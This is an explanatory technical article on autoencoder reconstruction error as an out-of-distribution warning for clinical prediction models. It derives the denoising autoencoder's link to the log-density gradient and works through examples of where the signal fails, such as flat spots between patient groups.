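# Autoencoder reconstruction error as a warning signal for unfamiliar patients in clinical AI

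## Clinical models, unfamiliar patients and autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input, and its reconstruction error measures how much the copy differs from the original. In clinical machine learning, developers train one model to predict an outcome such as death or sepsis, and train an autoencoder to reproduce the same patients' records. If the autoencoder reproduces a new patient's record badly, the software warns the clinician not to rely on the prediction for that patient. The method assumes that patients with high reconstruction error are unlike those in the training data, and that the prediction model tends to be wrong about such patients.

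Researchers mostly test safeguards of this kind on one task, predicting death in intensive care. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a public benchmark from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. One of its tasks is to predict, from the first 48 hours of a stay, whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, used 21,139 such stays, about 13% of which ended in death. They split the 48-hour record of each of 14 measurements (such as heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood glucose) into seven overlapping stretches and computed six statistics per stretch, including the mean, the maximum and the number of readings. This gives the model 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features per patient.

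A neural network trained on these features reached an AUROC of 85%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. Harutyunyan and colleagues also found that their neural networks were reasonably calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk die.

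Both figures are averages over *in-distribution* patients, meaning patients from the same distribution as the training data. The averages may not hold for *out-of-distribution* (OOD) patients, who come from any other distribution. When Ulmer and colleagues left newborns out of training and then tested their models on newborns, the AUROC fell to between 34% and 52%. At 34%, a model usually assigns a higher risk to a newborn who survived than to one who died.

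### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A clinical model often makes a confident prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data, rather than returning a risk near 50%. A made-up model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the log-odds of death are −2 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the patient's temperature in standard deviations above the training average, which is 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. A patient at 37 °C gets a risk of 12%, and one at 38.4 °C gets 27%. If a nurse types 98.6, the normal reading in Fahrenheit, into the Celsius field, *t* is 88, the log-odds are 42, and the predicted risk of death is 100% to more than fifteen decimal places.

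Large networks behave much the same way. Most of them consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible patients into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. If all of a patient's features are multiplied by an ever larger factor, the patient eventually stays inside a single region, where the gap between the outputs for "dies" and "survives" keeps growing. The predicted probability of one of them therefore tends to 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every starting point, on the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear weights in a region.

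Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to a single feature growing to extreme values and to common uncertainty measures, including those that compare the predictions of several networks. Under their assumptions, uncertainty settles at a fixed level as the feature grows, so it cannot distinguish an unusual patient from a far more unusual one. The experiments in *Trust Issues* are consistent with this. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, most of their networks became more certain about the corrupted records than about the intact ones.

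These proofs concern extreme inputs, so they explain the Fahrenheit slip well. They are a poor explanation of what happens when a forty-year-old's data go into a model trained on people over seventy, because nothing about that patient is extreme. The model extends the pattern it found in older people to the younger patient, and whether the pattern still holds is a medical question that can't be answered by theorems about ReLU units.

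### How unfamiliar patients arrive

A patient can look unfamiliar to a clinical model for reasons ranging from a charting error to a new disease. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert in April 2020 because it had begun to fire spuriously during the Covid-19 pandemic.

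Moving a model to a new hospital can have a similar effect. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared two American intensive-care datasets and one Swiss one, with 216,536 stays in total. Depending on the pair, 18 to 29 of 48 measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. In samples that large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the differences is more informative. Seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the two American datasets, compared with 16 or 18 between the Swiss dataset and an American one. A sepsis model trained on MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, had an AUROC of 67.6% on the Swiss patients, while the same kind of model trained on Swiss data reached 74.8%.

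Changes in protocol are harder to notice. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, followed a death-prediction model across seven Toronto hospitals and 143,049 patients. At one hospital, the number of orders changed for two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting), and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 12 percentage points. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, but the researchers detected no shift. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, found that the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes split twelve years of Boston data into two periods, and they linked the change to worse death prediction.

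### Changed patients and changed relations

These cases mix two things that need separating. Write *x* for a patient's features and *y* for the outcome. The distribution of patients and outcomes together factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes who the patients are and p(y | x) describes how their features relate to what happens to them. A change in p(x) is a *covariate shift*; a change in p(y | x) is a *concept shift*. (The literature also has a name, prior shift, for a change in how common the outcome is.) *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a bedside monitoring system, has an example of each. A specialist heart centre admits patients whose cardiac markers run higher than those in a general hospital, which is covariate shift. A hospital that intervenes earlier sees fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological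 state, which is concept shift.

It can be hard to classify a real episode as concept shift or covariate shift. Finlayson and colleagues treat the Michigan shutdown as a concept shift, in which the pandemic altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, a Healthcare IT News article, describes a study that counted 43% more alerts in total. The researchers thought that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients could explain why a larger share of patients set off an alert, which would be covariate shift. Both explanations could be true, but an autoencoder receives only *x*, not the outcome, so it can miss a concept shift. If a hospital begins to treat earlier and the first 48 hours of data look the same as before, the reconstruction error will not change even though the predictions have become less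 accurate.

Ulmer and colleagues therefore define OOD by p(x) alone. They count a patient as OOD if the distribution of features has changed, whether or not p(y | x) has also changed.

### The density and local fit principles

Saria and Subbaswamy's *Tutorial* (2019) on safe and reliable machine learning describes two tests for deciding whether to accept a prediction for a particular patient. The *density principle* is to trust a prediction only if the patient resembles the training data. The *local fit principle* is to trust it only if the model was accurate on similar training patients. Clinical researchers now use the tutorial's names for these tests. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) credit it in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, where they apply both tests to predictions of death in intensive care. In *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, Schulam and Saria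 (2019) trace the ideas behind the tests to work by Leonard and colleagues in 1992.

A patient can satisfy either the density principle or the local fit principle without satisfying the other. In the Toronto study, the model ranked patients with circulatory disease well (AUROC 86%) and patients with cancer less well (77%). Both groups were in the training data, so a typical cancer patient satisfies the density principle, and only the local fit principle gives a reason for extra caution. The Python package RelAI (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) assesses the reliability of each prediction along these lines.

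Both principles depend on what "resembles" means, which is hard to define for patient records. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, point out that records mix categories with continuous values, cover different spans of time, and contain items of very unequal importance. One odd heart-rate reading, for example, does not matter as much as one unexpected drug. A plain distance between two lists of 588 numbers ignores all of this. An autoencoder avoids the need to choose a distance because it learns from the training records which combinations of values are normal.

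### What an autoencoder does

The autoencoder that Ulmer and colleagues chose for MIMIC-III takes in the 588 features of one patient, each rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The next layer has 75 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the 588 inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A middle layer of only 15 units then computes its own weighted sums of those 75 values. The second half of the network widens again, usually as a mirror image of the first (15 to 75 to 588), and outputs 588 numbers, the *reconstruction* r(x), which depend on the patient's features only through the 15 middle values.

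The *residual* is the reconstruction minus the input, r(x) − x, one entry per feature. The *reconstruction error* is its squared length:

e(x) = ‖r(x) − x‖² = (r₁ − x₁)² + (r₂ − x₂)² + … + (r₅₈₈ − x₅₈₈)².

Some researchers divide the error by the number of features to get a mean. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average e(x) over the training patients. Since 15 numbers cannot hold 588 unrelated ones, the network has to exploit regularities in the training patients' data.

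Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so an autoencoder with these three features and a middle layer of two units can store two numbers and recover the third. A linear autoencoder that has learned this rule returns the nearest set of values that obeys it. If a patient is charted at 120 systolic, 80 diastolic and 93 mean, the output almost matches the input, and the squared error is 0.07. If someone types 39 instead of 93, each value is still plausible on its own for an intensive-care patient, but together they break the rule. The nearest values that obey it are about 108, 57 and 74, and the squared error rises to roughly 1,900.

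The intuition behind using reconstruction error is that familiar inputs are easier for an autoencoder to copy than unfamiliar ones. Ulmer and colleagues expect this pattern, and add that an autoencoder does not explicitly estimate how dense the data are around a patient.

A *denoising autoencoder* is trained to recover clean records from noisy ones. The developer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the *noise level*) to each training record, and the network must output the original. Copying the input would reproduce the noise, so the network has to move each corrupted record back towards where real records lie. For small σ, its residual on an uncorrupted input is approximately σ² times the log-density gradient, which gives the direction and rate of steepest increase in the log of the data density. Plain autoencoders lack this theoretical basis. *Trust Issues* used a plain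 autoencoder, so its results do not test the theory directly.

### Near, far and AUROC

The difficulty of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) patients depends on how far they are from the training data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) uses two kinds of OOD patients. For *near-OOD* patients, it splits one dataset by a characteristic such as age, trains on one part (say, patients over 70) and treats the rest as OOD. The two groups overlap heavily in most features. *Far-OOD* patients come from a different dataset, with different hospitals and care protocols.

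An *anomaly score* is any number meant to be higher for OOD inputs. AUROC measures how well the score separates OOD patients from in-distribution patients. As with deaths and survivors above, it is the probability that a random patient from the first group gets a higher score than a random patient from the second. Here are invented reconstruction errors for ten patients.

| Patients | Reconstruction errors | Pairs where the OOD patient's error is higher | AUROC |
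|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | – | – |
| Near-OOD | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Far-OOD | 2.1, 3.5, 6.0 | 12 of 12 | 100% |

Ranked by error, the near-OOD patient at 0.4 is above one in-distribution patient, the one at 0.8 is above three, and the one at 1.0 is above all four, which makes eight of the twelve pairs. The gap between results can be larger on real data. On eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, the autoencoder of Azizmalayeri and colleagues reached 96.5% when the OOD patients came from MIMIC-IV, and 50.0% when the only difference was age.

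A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm, because AUROC does not account for how rare OOD patients are. If one patient in a hundred is OOD, a detector that flags every OOD patient and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

Low error does not prove that a patient is familiar either. The blood-pressure network above would copy a record of 600, 450 and 500 without any error because those values obey its rule, although no living patient has them. A model can also be right about an unfamiliar patient. Ulmer and colleagues found that the records in MIMIC-III and eICU hardly overlap, yet a death-prediction network trained on either one reached an AUROC of 87% on the other. On newborns, however, the models did no better than chance. The method therefore needs separate evidence that reconstruction error tracks unfamiliarity and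 that unfamiliarity tracks wrong predictions.

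## How a denoising autoencoder estimates the gradient of the log-density

A denoising autoencoder r receives a noisy record x̃ = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Training minimizes the average of ‖r(x̃) − x‖² over many clean records x and many draws of ε. Although this loss does not include the density of the data, the residual of the best possible denoiser has an exact formula that contains only σ and the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data.

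### The best denoiser is an average

Many clean records could have produced the same noisy record. Suppose a lab value reads 1.2 after the developer has added noise, the clean value must be either 1.0 or 1.4, and 1.0 is three times as common among patients. Both values are 0.2 away from 1.2, so the noise was equally likely to turn either one into 1.2, and the odds stay at three to one in favor of 1.0. The network must output one number, and the one with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average, ¾ × 1.0 + ¼ × 1.4 = 1.1.

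In general, write m(x̃) for the *posterior mean*, the average of all clean records that could have produced x̃, each weighted by its probability given x̃. For any output r,

E[‖r − x‖² | x̃] = ‖r − m(x̃)‖² + E[‖x − m(x̃)‖² | x̃].

The final term does not depend on r, so the loss is lowest when r = m(x̃). The remaining loss is the variance of the clean record given the noisy one, which no network can remove.

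### From the average to the gradient

In the example, the output of 1.1 lies on the side of the reading where patients are more common. With Gaussian noise, the size of this shift follows from a few lines of calculus. Let p be the density of clean records and φ the density of the noise, which is proportional to exp(−‖ε‖²/2σ²). The density of noisy records is

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ φ(x̃ − x) p(x) dx,

a blurred copy of p. Differentiating φ(x̃ − x) with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ², so

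∇p_σ(x̃) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − x̃) φ(x̃ − x) p(x) dx.

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x̃). The left side becomes ∇log p_σ(x̃). On the right, φ(x̃ − x) p(x) / p_σ(x̃) is the density of x given x̃, by Bayes' rule, so the integral turns into the average of x − x̃ over the candidate clean records, which is m(x̃) − x̃. Rearranging gives

m(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇log p_σ(x̃).

The best denoiser therefore shifts the noisy record by σ² times the gradient of the noisy data's log-density. This is exact for every σ.

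Hyvärinen (2024), in *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising*, gives this proof and some of the history. Miyasawa published the identity in 1961. Robbins in 1956 and Efron in 2011 credited it to Maurice Tweedie, and most people now call it Tweedie's formula. *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) points to a still earlier appearance, in a work that credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington. The formula is now standard material for students of diffusion models, which generate images by running a denoiser at many noise levels. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, derives it to explain why denoising amounts to learning the log-density gradient, which this literature calls the *score*.

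The early statisticians had only noisy measurements and needed the gradient to clean them. An autoencoder's developer starts with clean records, adds noise, and trains the network to remove it. After training, (r(x̃) − x̃)/σ² estimates the gradient. Pascal Vincent made this connection in 2011 and called it *denoising score matching*. He proved that fitting a function ψ(x̃) to the known quantity (x − x̃)/σ² is equivalent to fitting it to the unknown ∇log p_σ(x̃). If the network has the form r(x̃) = x̃ + σ²ψ(x̃), the fitting loss is the denoising loss divided by σ⁴, so the same function ψ minimizes both. Vincent's proof covered networks of a particular form, and *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling* (2020) extends it to denoising autoencoders in general.

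The gradient is much easier to learn than the density itself. A density must integrate to one, and with hundreds of features the normalizing constant that ensures this is usually infeasible to compute. Multiplying the density p by a positive constant doesn't change ∇log p, so the network can learn the gradient without computing the normalizing constant.

### What happens as the noise shrinks

The identity concerns the blurred density p_σ, whereas the question for a clinician is how the patient compares with p, the density of real records. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out the limit of small noise. They write the best denoiser as an average of the points around x, each counted in proportion to its density:

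r\*(x) = E[p(x + ε)(x + ε)] / E[p(x + ε)] = x + E[p(x + ε) ε] / E[p(x + ε)].

For small ε, p(x + ε) is approximately p(x) + ∇p(x)·ε. The noise is symmetric around zero, so p(x)ε averages to zero, and (∇p(x)·ε)ε averages to σ²∇p(x). The denominator tends to p(x). Since ∇p/p = ∇log p,

r\*(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²),

where o(σ²) stands for a remainder that becomes negligible next to σ² as σ goes to zero. The reconstruction error is therefore

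e(x) ≈ σ⁴ ‖∇log p(x)‖².

Because the error scales with σ⁴, halving σ divides every patient's error by about 16, so a hospital can't reuse one network's threshold for another with a different noise level. The factor σ⁴ does not affect how a single network ranks patients. Alain and Bengio point out that the residual stays proportional to the gradient even if σ is unknown, provided that σ was small.

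Alain and Bengio's formula implies that reconstruction error measures how steeply the log-density changes around a record. This corrects an older interpretation by Ranzato and colleagues, who in 2008 treated the error as an energy, meaning minus the log-density up to a constant, which would make it a direct measure of how rare the record is. If patients form a single bell-shaped cloud, the log-density gets steeper with distance from the centre, so rarer records mostly have larger errors. In data with other shapes, a rare record can have a small error, because the gradient is also zero at some low-density points, such as those midway between two clusters.

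The proof has two restrictions that matter for unusual patients. It holds one point at a time, so a σ small enough for the formula to be accurate at one patient may be too large at another. It also requires p(x) to be nonzero. A record with zero density never occurs in training, so the loss doesn't constrain the output there, and Alain and Bengio call the correct value undefined. The exact identity for p_σ avoids this second restriction because Gaussian noise can move a record to any point, so the blurred density is positive everywhere and its gradient always exists.

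### Two lab values worked by hand

In this invented example, haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells that normally rise and fall together, follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.95 after standardization, and the noise level is σ = 0.1. A concordant patient has both values 1.5 standard deviations above average, at (1.5, 1.5). A discordant patient has high haemoglobin and low haematocrit, at (1.5, −1.5). Checking each test separately would treat the two patients alike, because all their values are 1.5 standard deviations from average. About 13% of patients are at least that far from average on any one test.

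Two values a and b can be described by the coordinates s = (a + b)/√2, which measures how high they are together, and d = (a − b)/√2, which measures how far they disagree. These coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The noise adds σ² = 0.01 to each variance, which gives 1.96 and 0.06. A Gaussian with mean zero and variance v has log-density gradient −u/v at the point u. The best denoiser therefore shifts s by −0.01s/1.96 and d by −0.01d/0.06.

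The concordant patient has s = 2.12 and d = 0. The shift is 0.011, the reconstruction is (1.492, 1.492), and the squared error is 0.00012. The discordant patient has s = 0 and d = 2.12. The shift is 0.354, the reconstruction is (1.25, −1.25), and the squared error is 0.125. The discordant patient's error is larger by a factor of (1.96/0.06)², or roughly 1,070. The average error over all patients from this distribution is 0.0014, so the discordant patient's error is 87 times the average and the concordant patient's is less than a tenth of it.

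The small-noise formula, which uses p in place of p_σ, gives an error of 0.18 for the discordant patient and a ratio of about 1,520. It overshoots because σ = 0.1 is not very small compared with 0.22, the standard deviation of d among real patients.

A rarer patient can have a smaller reconstruction error if the density is less steep at that point. A patient at (10, 10) is about 500 times less likely under this distribution than the discordant one, but the density falls off slowly in the direction of s. The best denoiser's error is therefore 0.005, which is 24 times smaller than for the discordant patient. This is still more than three times the average error, so only a strict threshold would catch the patient.

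### Second derivatives and the contractive penalty

The derivative of the reconstruction contains further information about the density. Let J be the *Jacobian* of r, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes. Alain and Bengio proved, for a close relative of the denoising autoencoder, that

J(x) = I + σ² ∂²log p(x)/∂x² + o(σ²),

where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting I and dividing by σ² therefore estimates the second derivatives of the log-density, which describe how quickly the gradient itself changes.

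In the two-lab example, the autoencoder multiplies a small change in s by 0.995 and a small change in d by 0.833. The estimated second derivatives are −0.5 and −16.7, so the density falls off gently as both values rise together and sharply as they diverge. In general, J is close to 1 in directions where real patients vary and smaller in directions where they hardly vary.

This result also has an exact version. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) extends Tweedie's formula from the mean of the clean record to its higher moments. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) use the identity for the covariance, which for simple additive noise is Cov[x | x̃] = σ²J(x̃). The Jacobian J therefore also measures how uncertain the clean record remains after denoising. Javid et al. build an anomaly score from the sensitivity of a network's intermediate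 layers, arguing that two inputs with the same reconstruction error can still differ in this sensitivity.

A true gradient has a symmetric Jacobian, and ordinary networks do not enforce this. For a network with one hidden layer, Alain and Bengio showed that symmetry would require the output weights to mirror the input weights. They got better results without that restriction. The residual of a real network therefore approximates a gradient but need not be the exact gradient of any log-density.

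The derivatives also explain why a different type of autoencoder leads to the same formula. For small noise, r(x + ε) is approximately r(x) + Jε. Put this into the denoising loss and average over the noise, and the loss for one record becomes

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖J(x)‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. Training with a little noise is thus nearly the same as ordinary reconstruction with a penalty on sensitivity to the input. Autoencoders with such a penalty are called contractive. Rifai and colleagues introduced them in 2011 with a penalty on the first half of the network only. Alain and Bengio put it on the whole network and proved that minimizing the penalized loss again gives x + σ²∇log p(x) for small σ.

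The two-lab example shows how the penalty produces a gradient. If the network multiplies a coordinate with variance v by a, imperfect copying adds v(1 − a)² to the average loss and sensitivity adds σ²a². The sum is smallest at a = v/(v + σ²), which is 0.995 for s and 0.833 for d, the same factors as before. Shrinking s would add a lot to the loss because patients differ so much in it, while shrinking d adds little, so the network shrinks d more and leaves a larger residual there.

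### Experiments on a line and a spiral

Alain and Bengio first checked the theory on a known one-dimensional density. They divided the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 into 1,000 points, treated the reconstruction at each point as a free variable, and computed the best denoising and contractive solutions directly. As σ fell from 1.00 to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.06, the two estimates of the gradient came closer to each other and to the true gradient. The experiment confirms the small-σ limit, but it used no network or training sample, so it did not test whether a network can learn the gradient from data.

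Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder with two inputs and 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, using noise with σ = 0.01. The residuals, drawn as arrows, pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral and almost disappeared on the spiral itself. The results depended on the random starting weights and noise draws, and the model could behave undesirably far from the data, so they trained it several times and showed two of the most visually appealing outcomes. Their figures are good evidence that a network can learn the gradient field, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

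They also reported a failure in another network trained on spiral data. Its residuals behaved well near the spiral but were, in their words, "out of control" farther away. Some arrows led to a spurious resting point where there were no data. They attributed this to noise so small that too few training examples reached the outer regions, and found that enough training with larger noise typically removed the problem.

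### Choosing the noise level

The failure on the spiral is a serious problem for a safeguard meant to flag unfamiliar patients, who by definition lie away from the training data. The network learns what to do in those regions only if noise carries training records into them. The two-lab example lets us calculate how often that happens. The table gives the ratio of the discordant patient's error to the concordant patient's for an ideal denoiser. It also gives the share of noisy training records in which the two values disagree at least as much as they do in the discordant patient.

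| Noise level σ | Discordant error ÷ concordant error | Noisy training records with as much disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,070 | fewer than 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 0.5 | 54 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 | 8 | about 1 in 26 |
| 2 | 2 | about 1 in 3 |

At σ = 0.1, the ideal denoiser separates the patients best, but no hospital could supply a training record near the discordant patient. The network would have to extrapolate there, and the error ratio of 1,070 would hold only if it extrapolated correctly. It might do so in this case, because the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data is linear and a linear rule extends well, but it might not with real records. At σ = 2, the network has plenty of training data around the discordant patient, but the noise blurs the correlation so much that the two errors differ by a factor of only two.

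Alain and Bengio also saw this blurring. They trained a denoiser with σ = 0.1 on a curve in ten dimensions and used it to generate new points, which looked like the original data with noise of about that size added. Hyvärinen treats the effect as a known bias, because even with unlimited data, denoising training gives the gradient of the noisy density rather than the original.

The most direct evidence on the choice of σ for tabular data comes from Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany's *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026). On 57 datasets, they trained on normal records only and used the length of the estimated gradient as the anomaly score. Using one noise level for all features gave an average area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) of 0.584, compared with 0.550 for an earlier method that trains on many levels at once. Chance performance on this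 measure equals the share of anomalies.

Choosing a separate σ for each feature raised the average to 0.627. The rule starts at 0.5 and gives more noise to features with heavy tails, within limits of 0.1 and 2.0. It measures how heavy the tails are by *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the standardized values, which is 3 for a Gaussian. A feature with a kurtosis of 6 gets a σ of about 1.0. A heavy-tailed feature has most of its values in a narrow range and a few far outside it, so the larger noise is meant to push ordinary training records out to where the rare ones are.

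When the noise level σⱼ differs between features, the identity gives a residual for feature j of σⱼ² times the gradient in that feature. For the same gradient, a feature with twice the noise therefore contributes 16 times as much to the squared error, unless the software rescales it. Livernoche and colleagues reduce this imbalance by training the network to predict the noise in units of σⱼ.

In medical images, the pattern of the noise also matters. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) found that models trained with independent noise on every pixel were poor at detecting tumours and other lesions in brain scans, and that adjusting the noise's magnitude and spatial resolution improved detection. Coarse noise affects neighbouring pixels together. If it is Gaussian, Tweedie's formula still applies, with the noise's covariance matrix in place of σ². For patient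 records, the analogous step would be adding noise that shifts related lab values together.

None of these results gives a value of σ for hospital data. A developer could tune σ on known OOD patients, but the patients who later cause problems may be of a different kind. For this reason, Livernoche and colleagues designed their rule to work without labelled anomalies.

### Clean or noised inputs at test time

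The calculations so far assume that the software feeds a new patient's record to the network unchanged and computes ‖r(x) − x‖². A common alternative, especially with diffusion models, is to add noise to the record, denoise it with the network, and measure the output's distance from the original record. The software averages this distance over many noise draws and often over several noise levels. Researchers call both quantities reconstruction error, although they can differ greatly.

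The expansion from the contractive penalty shows that, for small noise, the noised-input error is approximately ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J(x)‖², the clean-input error plus a term for the network's sensitivity. In the two-lab example, this extra term is 0.01 × (0.995² + 0.833²) = 0.0168 for every patient. It raises the concordant patient's error from 0.00012 to 0.0170 and the discordant patient's from 0.125 to 0.142, so the ratio of the discordant patient's error to the concordant patient's falls from 1,070 to about 8.

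The order of the patients stays the same here if the software averages over enough noise draws. With a single draw, chance can outweigh the differences between ordinary patients. In real data J varies between patients, so the two recipes can rank them differently.

The average noised-input error over familiar patients equals the total variance of the clean record given the noisy one, which is the part of the loss that no network can remove. *EigenScore* (2025), an OOD detector built on diffusion models, uses this fact. In the example, the average is 0.0183. The concordant patient's error is slightly below this, and the discordant patient's is almost eight times the average.

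Neither recipe measures the density itself at a single noise level. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, proved that the noised-input error does so once it covers all noise levels. Let γ = 1/σ². Then −log p(x) equals half the integral of the noised-input error over all values of γ, plus terms that are the same for every x. (Those terms have to be subtracted inside the integral, because each part is infinite by itself.)

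In the two-lab example, half the integral is 6.3 higher for the patient at (10, 10) than for the discordant patient, which is exactly the difference between their log-densities. The integrated error therefore ranks the rarer patient first, whereas the clean-input error at σ = 0.1 ranked that patient far lower. The method requires one network that denoises well at every noise level, or several networks, and many more computations per patient. Kong and colleagues note that the result is exact only for the best possible denoiser, and that a real implementation adds errors from both the network and the numerical integration.

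### What the theorem requires

Alain and Bengio's result holds in what they call a "perfect world scenario", with a network flexible enough to represent the best denoiser, unlimited training data, perfect minimization of the loss and a small σ. The features must also be continuous, which diagnosis codes and counts are not, because a gradient requires a density that changes smoothly.

*Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling* bounds the error in a gradient estimated from a finite number of records. The bound becomes tighter as the number of records grows and looser as the family of networks becomes more flexible. Because it limits the average squared error over noisy records from the training distribution, an estimate can satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong in a region that such records almost never reach, where an OOD patient is likely to be.

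In such regions, a trained network's output depends partly on how it extrapolates. *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) argues that an autoencoder is not properly trained where data are very rare, and tends to move inputs from there back to the region it was trained on. The reconstruction error is then high, which helps detection, but it no longer follows the gradient formula. If so, a flag for a patient far from the training data may be correct for reasons that the theorem does not cover. This behaviour is not reliable, however, because an input close to the spiral network's spurious resting point would have a low error.

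The training records must also be ones that the hospital wants to treat as familiar, because a denoiser learns the density of whatever is in the training set, including charting errors. Livernoche and colleagues measured this effect by leaving anomalies in the training data. Their method's average AUC-PR was 0.188, and it rose to 0.343 when they dropped the records with the longest estimated gradients during training.

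### Why a plain bottleneck autoencoder measures something else

An autoencoder with unlimited capacity, no noise and no penalty could copy every input perfectly, so its error would be zero for every patient. Either noise or a narrow middle layer can prevent this, but they lead to different quantities. A narrow layer confines the network's outputs to a surface with at most as many dimensions as the layer has units, and the reconstruction error is then roughly the squared distance from the patient's record to that surface.

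For the two lab values, a linear autoencoder with one middle unit learns the line on which both values are equal. It replaces each value with the average of the two, as principal component analysis does. The table compares its errors with those of the best denoiser at σ = 0.1.

| Patient | Log-density relative to the average patient | Denoiser, clean input | Denoiser, noised input | One-unit bottleneck |
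|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | −1.2 | 0.0001 | 0.017 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | −45 | 0.125 | 0.142 | 4.5 |
| (10, 10) | −51 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0 |

The bottleneck easily detects the discordant patient, but it gives the patient at (10, 10) an error of zero, for the same reason that the blood-pressure network copied 600, 450 and 500 perfectly. Its error also doesn't depend on how tightly patients cluster around the line. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the two tests would often disagree, but the discordant patient's error would still be 4.5. The denoiser's error at σ = 0.1 would fall from 0.125 to about 0.002, because the density would drop much more gradually away from the line.

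Alain and Bengio proved their result only for denoising and contractive autoencoders, but they believed it applied to regularized autoencoders in general. Their intuition was that any pressure towards a flat reconstruction would produce similar residuals.

Training a bottleneck network with noise is not enough to make the theorem apply. The theorem needs r(x) to approach x as the noise shrinks, and a network whose outputs lie on a narrow surface can't do that for records off the surface. With one middle unit, the discordant patient's error stays at about 4.5 however small σ becomes. The spiral network, by contrast, had 500 hidden units for every input. The autoencoder that Ulmer and colleagues used for intensive-care patients had 15 middle units for 588 inputs, so even if it had been trained with noise, its error would mostly have measured distance from a surface.

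## Unusual inputs that are reconstructed well

An autoencoder can reconstruct a patient's record with low error even when the patient is unlike any in the training data. Some of these failures follow from the theory and would remain with a perfect denoiser and unlimited data. Others occur because a trained network extends the patterns it has learned to regions with no training patients. Researchers have proposed fixes for both, but have tested most of them on images rather than patient records.

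### Flat spots between patient groups

The best denoiser's residual is σ² times the gradient of the log-density, so its reconstruction error is zero wherever the log-density is flat. The log-density is flat at the top of a peak, where patients are most common, and also at the bottom of a valley, where they are rarest.

Suppose patients fall into two equally large groups on some measurement, one centred at −3 and the other at 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density at the midpoint, 0, is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the density at either peak, and only one patient in 3.5 million would fall within 0.5 of it. But the density is symmetric about 0, so its gradient there is zero, and so is the reconstruction error. Most patients in either group have a small positive error, so a detector would rank a patient at 0 as the most familiar.

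In an autoencoder that Alain and Bengio trained on spiral data, the residuals shrink to almost nothing halfway between two arms of the spiral, and they point toward different arms on either side of that midline. Something similar must happen on any path between two dense regions, because the gradient of the data density along the path has to change sign.

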